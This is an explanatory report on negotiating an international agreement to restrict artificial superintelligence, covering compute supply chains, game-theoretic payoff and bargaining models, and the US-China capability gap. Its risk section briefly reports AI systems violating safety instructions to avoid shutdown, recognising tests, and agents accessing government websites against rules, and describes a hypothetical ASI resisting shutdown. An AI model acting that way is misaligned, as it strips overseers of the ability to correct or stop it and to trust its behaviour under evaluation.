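# Negotiating an international agreement on artificial superintelligence

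## What an agreement on superintelligence would govern

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026 nobody has built it, though several leading AI companies want to. Under an international agreement on ASI, governments would forbid its development, delay it, or set conditions that a developer must meet first. No binding treaty on ASI exists, but researchers have drafted such agreements, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI.

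Most arms control treaties limit weapons that inspectors can count. ASI is a possible future product of current research, so a treaty on it would have to govern things that exist today: chips, data centres, the computing jobs that produce new models, research methods and researchers.

### Superintelligence, frontier AI and ordinary AI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of AI. Narrow AI works only in a specific domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be much more capable than AGI, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs.

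The step from AGI to ASI might be short. An AI that can do AI research could help build a better AI researcher, which could in turn build an even better one. People in the field call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that brilliant ideas still must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. That is a good reason to expect a slower effect on the world, but a weaker reason to expect the research loop to stall.

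*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks developers are not on track to make ASI safe. The treaty would stop progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system could set off gains too fast to control.

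Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models every year. Today's frontier models beat most people at many tests and are still not ASI. Negotiators would need a firmer definition, and existing ones differ. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold for computing power. Scher and colleagues rely on a FLOP threshold, a cap on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A definition based on ability is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test a model until it has been built. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training, but that number is an imperfect proxy for ability.

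The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the US-Chinese "Super Intelligence Dialogue" reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) is not a negotiation about ASI in particular.

Most AI use has little to do with superintelligence. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and narrow systems do useful work such as screening eye scans for diabetic damage. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave current, safe applications alone. But the chips used to answer customers' questions can also train new models, so a treaty that permits one use and forbids the other has to distinguish between them.

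### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Developers show the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from instructions the developers wrote.

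The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Workers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the network learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the resulting base model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Finally, the developers connect the model to other software, such as tools for web access and filters against harmful content, and release it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

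Chips are the easiest of these inputs to limit, because so few companies can make them. At several steps of the supply chain, a single firm has 80% or more of the world market, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips; and Nvidia, in the United States, designs them. A treaty could track new chips from the factory onwards.

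The chips then go into data centres, which governments could find partly by their electricity use. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. A treaty could require large groups of chips to be kept in places open to inspectors.

A treaty could also cap training runs, but a cap on pre-training alone would miss much of the improvement in capability. Since early 2025, developers have drawn more of their gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. They can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation does not advance the frontier by itself, but it helps others catch up cheaply.

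Algorithms are harder to control than hardware. A better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap on computation would allow stronger models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. This is probably the most intrusive part of their plan, because people can develop algorithms without factories or power stations that inspectors could monitor.

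Research also needs staff, and a few firms in a few countries employ most of the engineers with the right skills. Inspectors could interview these engineers, and a treaty could protect those who report violations. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, and governments can learn less from monitoring researchers as AI does more of the research.

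A trained AI model is a file of weights, and once a developer has published it for download, nobody can recall it. This gives negotiators a strong reason to set limits before training.

### The dangers, and the dispute about them

The drafters are most concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way of regaining it. This concern comes from how AI is trained. Developers reward behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and nobody can reliably read the goal from the weights. An ASI with the wrong goal might consume resources that people need, even without any hostility towards them. It would also have a reason to resist being shut down, since that would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

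Existing AI systems provide some evidence for this concern about ASI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) discusses this episode. These systems broke rules but did not permanently escape human control, so the evidence is not conclusive.

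A race to ASI could also end in war. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead, and each may enter a crisis expecting to win. One that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss ASI as science fiction and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

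An AI that follows instructions can still cause harm if the person using it has bad aims. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

The remaining danger is concentrated power. A government could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and a state that had the only ASI might dominate all others. Such dominance could be a disaster for a country that is behind, even if the technology worked as its makers intended.

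These dangers give governments different reasons to negotiate. If ASI escapes control, the state that built it suffers along with everyone else, so a government that believes in this danger has a reason to restrain itself. A government that fears only a rival's victory wants its rival to be restrained.

Nobody can measure how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The survey is three years old, and the answers are opinions about a hypothetical case. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be intolerable, given how strictly governments regulate far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. In their view, a government doesn't have to think catastrophe is probable to want a halt.

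The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The World Internet Conference raises a more practical doubt about priorities. It ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. It still recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release.

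Opinion in China varies, however. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it for the journal's own view.

Policymakers need proof before they act, but the proof may come too late. The United Nations panel calls this the evidence dilemma. Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime.

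### Treaties, commitments, dialogues and regimes

Forms of cooperation between governments differ greatly in legal weight. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard body of rules on the subject, obliges parties to perform their treaties in good faith. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may have the right to suspend their own obligations. A treaty is binding in the sense that its parties have a legal duty to follow it, but it may not provide for inspectors or penalties.

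A political commitment is a promise that governments make without accepting a legal duty. Declarations and summit communiqués are usually political commitments. Governments can conclude them faster than binding agreements, and a government that breaks one risks its reputation and the other side's cooperation. On 20 November 2026, President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. Even if both governments regard this as a commitment, China's short record of their meeting contains little information about what it covers.

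In September 2026, AI executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. The commitment is voluntary and places no duty on any other country.

Participants in a dialogue commit to even less, since they agree only to talk. Examples include the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which member states discuss approaches to managing AI. The UN scientific panel supplies the Global Dialogue with evidence. *AI explained*, a United Nations guide from UNRIC, describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

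Political scientists call the wider arrangement that such pieces can form a "regime". In Stephen Krasner's influential 1982 account, a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that lead governments to expect certain conduct from one another in some field. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons combines the Non-Proliferation Treaty with international inspections and an informal group of exporting countries whose guidelines have no legal force. An ASI regime could also begin with informal pieces, whether or not a treaty followed.

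The Council of Europe opened one treaty on AI in general for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable an AI system may become.

### Who would have to agree

The United States is the leading state, whose developers have the most capable AI. China is the main lagging state, a rival that is behind but still competing. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

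That estimate is a reason to include middle powers, meaning states other than these two that have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect AI policy abroad. The Netherlands is one, if only because of ASML. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, currently take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

Companies built 91% of the notable models of 2025, but they cannot join a treaty as states do, so governments would have to bind them through domestic law. Officials now see mostly the safety data that developers choose to share. A state might therefore promise limits on work it does not fully understand.

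Three questions follow. Can states that are behind in AI, or have no leading AI of their own, get an agreement, and on what terms? What would an agreement have to contain for rivals to trust it? What have the talks under way in December 2026 achieved?

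## When states gain more from an agreement than from racing

A lagging state's chance of getting an agreement depends first on whether the leading state would want one. Each government has to compare the agreement with the race that would happen without it, and the value of holding back depends on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when restraint serves a state's own interest. The usual model has two players, the United States and China, and each can either race to build ASI or hold back.

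### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think an agreement is impossible often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would be better off cooperating. If the AI race has this structure, the United States should race if China races, to avoid losing, and also if China stops, to win more easily.

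In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone (Fortune, 2026). If both hunt the stag, or both hunt rabbits, neither gains by switching alone. Both outcomes are therefore stable, but the hunters are better off with the stag.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to ASI is a trust dilemma. In its illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. But if racing alone were worth 11 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Much therefore depends on how much a state would gain by racing while its rival holds back.

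States may also have nothing to negotiate. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a case called Deadlock, in which catastrophe is very unlikely and the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing. Both sides then prefer a race to a mutual pause.

### Joining an agreement and staying in it

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple way to calculate these choices. They have in mind agreements that rely on special devices in AI chips, but the calculation also works for other agreements whose violations can be detected. It uses four quantities:

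- **U(C)** is the value of cooperation, in which both sides keep the agreement and the present balance of power continues. It is set at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with cooperation.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in disaster for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control.
- **P(W|D)** is the chance that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect.

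Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. The expected value of defecting is therefore

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D).

A state that has joined should stay as long as cheating has a lower expected value than staying. If staying is worth 1, the expected value of cheating is the chance of winning the race, times the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so a state would gain from cheating only if it then had at least a 74% chance of winning. They think good monitoring could keep the chance below that, because a rival that quickly discovers the violation can start racing too.

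If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, cheating does not pay even for a state certain to win. That level is 1 − 1/U(W), or 33% when winning is worth 1.5. (The paper prints it as 1/U(W), but this does not follow from its own formula.)

States deciding whether to join face the same comparison, except that one side starts ahead. In an invented example, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. The leader wins 80% of the races that do not end in catastrophe, and the other side wins 20%.

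| Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the other side | Does the leader accept equal terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.30 | No |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | No |
| About 17% | 1.00 | 0.25 | Indifferent |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.21 | Yes |

The weaker side always prefers the agreement, because it would probably lose the race. The leader joins only if it thinks the risk is above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. It would for some plausible values, but at their own example values it would refuse unless the weaker side offered concessions.

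The leading state may be willing to join an agreement but not to stay in it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Racing openly is worth 0.96 to the leader, less than the agreement is worth, so it signs. If a secret head start would then raise its chance of winning to 90%, cheating is worth 1.08, and the leader has a reason to break the agreement. The other side would need more than an 83% chance of winning before it gained from cheating. Monitoring the leader therefore matters at least as much as monitoring the state that is behind.

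Some of the example's omissions make the agreement look too attractive. Most governments would rather lose to a foreign power than see everyone die, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing is worth 0.5 to the leader instead of 0, its break-even risk rises from 17% to 23%. The model also assumes that an agreement removes the danger completely. If a 10% chance of catastrophe remains under the agreement, the leader needs to expect at least a 25% chance without it for the agreement to be worthwhile. A weak treaty could therefore be worse for the leader than racing, even if the danger were large, because it would remove too little of the risk.

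The model also leaves out small violations, third countries and gradual changes in the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does model gradual changes. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable.

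In this model, the leader pauses when it has gone far enough beyond the safe level, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A state that is behind might find that easier to accept than a freeze on both. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, similar to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind a race to build ASI. These are that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even nuclear deterrence, and that governments would understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes these things has strong reasons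 not to race.

One reason for the United States to prefer an agreement is that China might attack American data centres to save its nuclear deterrent. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what ASI meant, but then China would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. Secrecy might also help, but a project this large would be hard to hide. The remaining possibility is that China holds back from attacking because it expects to win, which would mean the race is very close and the United States has no time to spare for safety. Successful Chinese spying would shrink the American lead, but preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

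The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous, since the ASI could defeat its makers' armed forces. AI would also have to improve very quickly to give one state a decisive lead, leaving little time to work out how to control it. If control succeeded, the few people in charge of the ASI would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it in the United States.

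This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because ASI would be decisive, but it does not prove that every state would gain by holding back. In one of the paper's own examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States stops. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad and cares only about its survival, it would build ASI.

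Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement could lower the chance of a Chinese ASI. If it brought that chance below 10%, the same government would prefer to stop. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument depends on effective verification. The argument also depends on governments wanting security more than dominance.

Rendall and colleagues make a related argument about the dangers of losing the race, war and loss of control. In the payoff model, the danger of losing lowers the chance of winning, while war and loss of control make up P(doom). They add that racing itself increases the chance of catastrophe because it takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. A government that estimates the risk from AI as it is today may therefore underestimate the risk of a race.

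They also doubt that China is racing to ASI. So far there has been none of the secrecy or tight control of technology seen in the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on exports of advanced chips. If they are right, an American race to ASI could provoke China into racing too. But Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about a lasting treaty than Katzke and Futerman, because better algorithms may eventually let people build ASI on widely available hardware. They think cooperation on safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

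Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that states can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The first claim depends on the second, because a state has little reason to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing so. Even with perfect verification, though, their case is convincing only if the leading state believes that the danger is large enough. In the worked example, restraint is the better choice for both sides at a 30% risk of catastrophe, but not for the leading state at 10%.

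### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. He reasoned that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, while two closely matched countries could not risk doing so. The leading country could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading AI company, also calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. It warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress people on an unprecedented scale.

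In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) likewise stress how much AI could add to a state's power. If that power is decisive, giving up a lead under a treaty may be a worse gamble for a state than racing.

The payoff model supports this view under some conditions. Suppose a large lead gives the United States a 95% chance of winning, and careful use of that lead lowers the risk of catastrophe to 5%. Racing is then worth about 1.35, far more than an equal agreement.

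Rendall and colleagues doubt that these conditions would hold. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with acceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown more interest in AI dominance than in alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intended. Scher and colleagues estimated a lead of about six months, which would not leave time for much extra safety work.

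Those who want to lead in AI can also want to slow it down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. The heads of other American AI companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

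Many opponents of an agreement expect the other side to cheat. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She argues that this confidence can come from shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without trust. Verification only has to make successful cheating unlikely enough that neither side wants to try, which is easier when both sides fear a race.

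Cheating would be harder to deter if companies could hide their best systems. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer rivals take to see a firm's new abilities, because the firm can build a bigger lead in the meantime. A treaty that covered only released models would not solve this problem.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more formal objection. Suppose China is going to build AGI whatever the United States does. Americans would then face the danger of a catastrophe whether or not their own country took part, so the danger gives them no reason to wait, and being first at least offers some chance of control. In the paper's equations, the harm from a catastrophe that affects everyone equally cancels out of each player's decision, so two governments could both fear disaster and still race.

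The result depends on the assumption that one side's restraint does not affect the other's choice. An agreement is meant to change that by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's. The same paper also finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when a state could break out, less stable. This is a serious problem for any treaty, because if a head start of a few days were enough to win, even quick detection would come too late and the cheater's chance of success would be close to 100%. In the payoff model, only a risk of catastrophe above 33% would then deter a state that valued winning at 1.5. An agreement would be safer if it stopped development well before that stage.

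A long pause would also delay the benefits of ASI, which might cure diseases, extend lives and make people much richer. Those who died during the pause would never benefit. The LessWrong discussion includes a prediction that leaders will start thinking about life extension at about the time they start taking extinction seriously. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

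Supporters of an agreement can reply that a delay, unlike extinction, may be temporary, and that a treaty can still allow today's useful AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to ASI. Delay would still mean losing some benefits, though fewer than if the treaty restricted all AI or the country gave up its wider technological lead. If lost benefits lower the agreement's value from 1 to 0.8, the leader in the worked example signs only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 33%. The length of a pause and the conditions for ending it therefore affect whether the leader joins.

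### Which beliefs decide the matter

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how a government's beliefs affect its choice to race or pause. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each make this choice, and a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how uncertain the states are about whether ASI can be built.

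Both states pause if they think losing control would be terrible enough, and both race if they fear defeat more. Between these extremes, the states may face a trust dilemma, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The weaker side in the worked example always prefers an agreement to an open race, but it may still prefer to race if the leader stops on its own. A unilateral American pause would therefore not show whether China would accept a mutual one.

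Scholars disagree about whether a close race makes cooperation easier. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the balance of power. But Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. The disagreement comes partly from what each side can observe. In the payoff model, two equal rivals that value winning at 1.5 would both sign, because even a race with no risk of catastrophe is worth only 0.75 to each. A near tie therefore makes an agreement easier to sign, but it also makes the agreement harder to keep unless cheating is detected quickly, because a small secret advantage could decide the race.

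The value of winning is probably the most important number after the risk of catastrophe, and it is at least as hard to estimate. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They think a state content with its present position might put it near 1, while one that valued every additional bit of territory or wealth equally might put it between 2 and 10. In the worked example, the leader would accept equal terms only if it saw a risk of at least 38% when the value is 2, or at least 58% when it is 3. An American government that mainly fears Chinese domination could accept an agreement that protects it from that, but one that wants to dominate the world itself would be much harder to satisfy. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

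Governments act on their own estimates, which may be inconsistent. If the United States and China each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, and both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, each would value the race at 1.08 and refuse equal terms. They cannot both be right about their chances, so better information about each other's progress might make an agreement possible, even if neither changed its view of the danger.

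Concern about the danger seems to be growing. Roussel and colleagues point to warnings from scientists and to polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But they think the room for a moratorium is still limited. Opinion polls are also weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis. Connor Martin suggests in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely despite the new alarm.

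## What a lagging power can bargain with

A state that expects to lose a race has more reason to stop it than its rival does, so the rival can demand concessions in return for stopping. The size of those concessions depends on each side's disagreement point, meaning what it can expect if negotiations fail. A state with a better disagreement point can hold out for better terms.

### How weakness changes the terms

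In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational parties would divide the benefits of a deal. If they would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, they should choose the shares x and y that make this product as large as possible:

(x − d₁) × (y − d₂)

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the parties leave no benefit unclaimed, parties in identical positions get identical shares, the units of measurement don't affect the outcome, and neither does removing options the parties would have rejected. If the two parties can transfer benefits freely between them, each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds.

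In the payoff example, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each state, for a total of 2. With a 30% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.84 to the leader and 0.21 to the lagging state. An agreement adds 0.95 to their combined payoff, and splitting that gain equally gives the leader about 1.32 and the lagging state about 0.68. With no chance of catastrophe, the same method gives them 1.45 and 0.55. The leader could then get 1.2 by racing, so the lagging state must accept 0.8 or less to get any deal.

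| Chance of catastrophe | Least the leader would accept | Least the lagging state would accept | Leader's share under Nash's rule | Lagging state's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.18 | 0.82 |

The leader's advantage shrinks as the danger grows, because the leader has more to lose from a catastrophe. A lagging state can therefore improve its terms by convincing the leader that the race is dangerous, although the leader has reason to distrust evidence of this from a rival.

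In this model, a deal becomes impossible when the race is worth more to the two states together than the agreement is. The lagging state's weakness alone does not prevent one. Suppose winning is worth 3 instead of 1.5. The leader would then accept equal terms only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 58% or more. If the lagging state can make concessions, a deal is possible at any risk above 33%, but below that no terms would satisfy both states.

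Real negotiations would be harder. Both governments may be too optimistic. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, even concessions cannot produce a deal unless both governments put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Benefits are also hard to transfer, because a state can hand over money or access to its markets but not its own security. If the leader needs a concession of 0.2 and the lagging state has only 0.1 to give, the talks fail even though both would have gained from a deal.

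Either side might break its promises. The lagging state could offer trade concessions and withdraw them later, and the leader could accept limits and drop them once it was close to winning, so each would want the other to go first. Under the American Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after international controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

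Finally, the gap between the two states changes. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects the incentives of governments entering an agreement to depend sensitively on the size of this gap.

### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

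Estimates in percentages make the race look closer. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% and called this the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower. These figures come from different tests and do not form a trend. They also do not contradict Epoch AI, because a gap of a few percent can take months to close.

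The gap may soon widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

But the number of months China is behind may be the wrong measure for a negotiator. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities China develops with its own chips, staff and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, found analysts who thought this only partly explained why the gap was narrowing. Chinese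 developers have also learned to do more with less computing power.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this idea. A follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader. The second source shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. In the paper's main case, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of the two countries.

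If the model is roughly right, the United States could pause alone for almost a year without China overtaking it. In Gan's simulation, that pause would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and if China paused too, the chance would fall only slightly further, to 27%. The United States could not safely pause alone for two years, but a joint pause of that length would cut the chance to 7%. A lagging power's restraint therefore matters most to a leader that wants a long pause. The 7% figure assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its development safely. If the follower then develops the same technology with weaker safety research, the chance is 79%, so the leader would also have to care about how safely the follower works.

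China's main weakness is computing power. The United States has about five times as much as China in the world's largest known AI clusters, and it has tried to preserve that advantage with export controls since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-running but uneven expansion of these controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a plan to license exports of advanced chips worldwide, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the plan.

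A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to use them remotely in another country's data centre. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by spreading the work out. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The United States also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that some would end up in China.

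The day after the rule took effect, Trump announced his agreement with Xi on "joint guardrails". The controls probably strengthen the American position in any talks, because they worsen China's prospects in a race and the United States could offer to relax them as part of a deal.

### Catching up and giving models away

A lagging state can get better terms most directly by catching up. In the example with a 30% risk, if China reduced the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, China's share would rise from 0.68 to about 0.9. Catching up requires chips that China has trouble getting, and it may lead American developers to speed up too.

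Matching the leader's compute would also make China harder to trust. Gan finds that a follower six months behind a halted leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A stronger China could ask for more, but it would probably have to accept more inspection in return.

Chinese developers also publish the weights of some of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind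 the best closed ones since January 2026.

Free or cheap models could reduce the profits that pay for American research. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, thinks China is already doing this by offering cheap models that are good enough for most users. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects the leading American companies to be fine, although he wants the United States to have open models of its own. Even if Wu is right, lower profits might slow a race to ASI without changing who is likely to win it.

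Open-weight models matter more for the agreement, because if one government that has agreed to limits lets its companies publish powerful models, other states and private groups can build on them outside the agreement. The United States might therefore make concessions in return for a Chinese promise to stop publishing models above some level of ability. China could offer only future restraint, since nobody can recall a published model. A threat to publish a really dangerous model would be less believable, because criminals could use it against China too.

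### Supplies, trade and side payments

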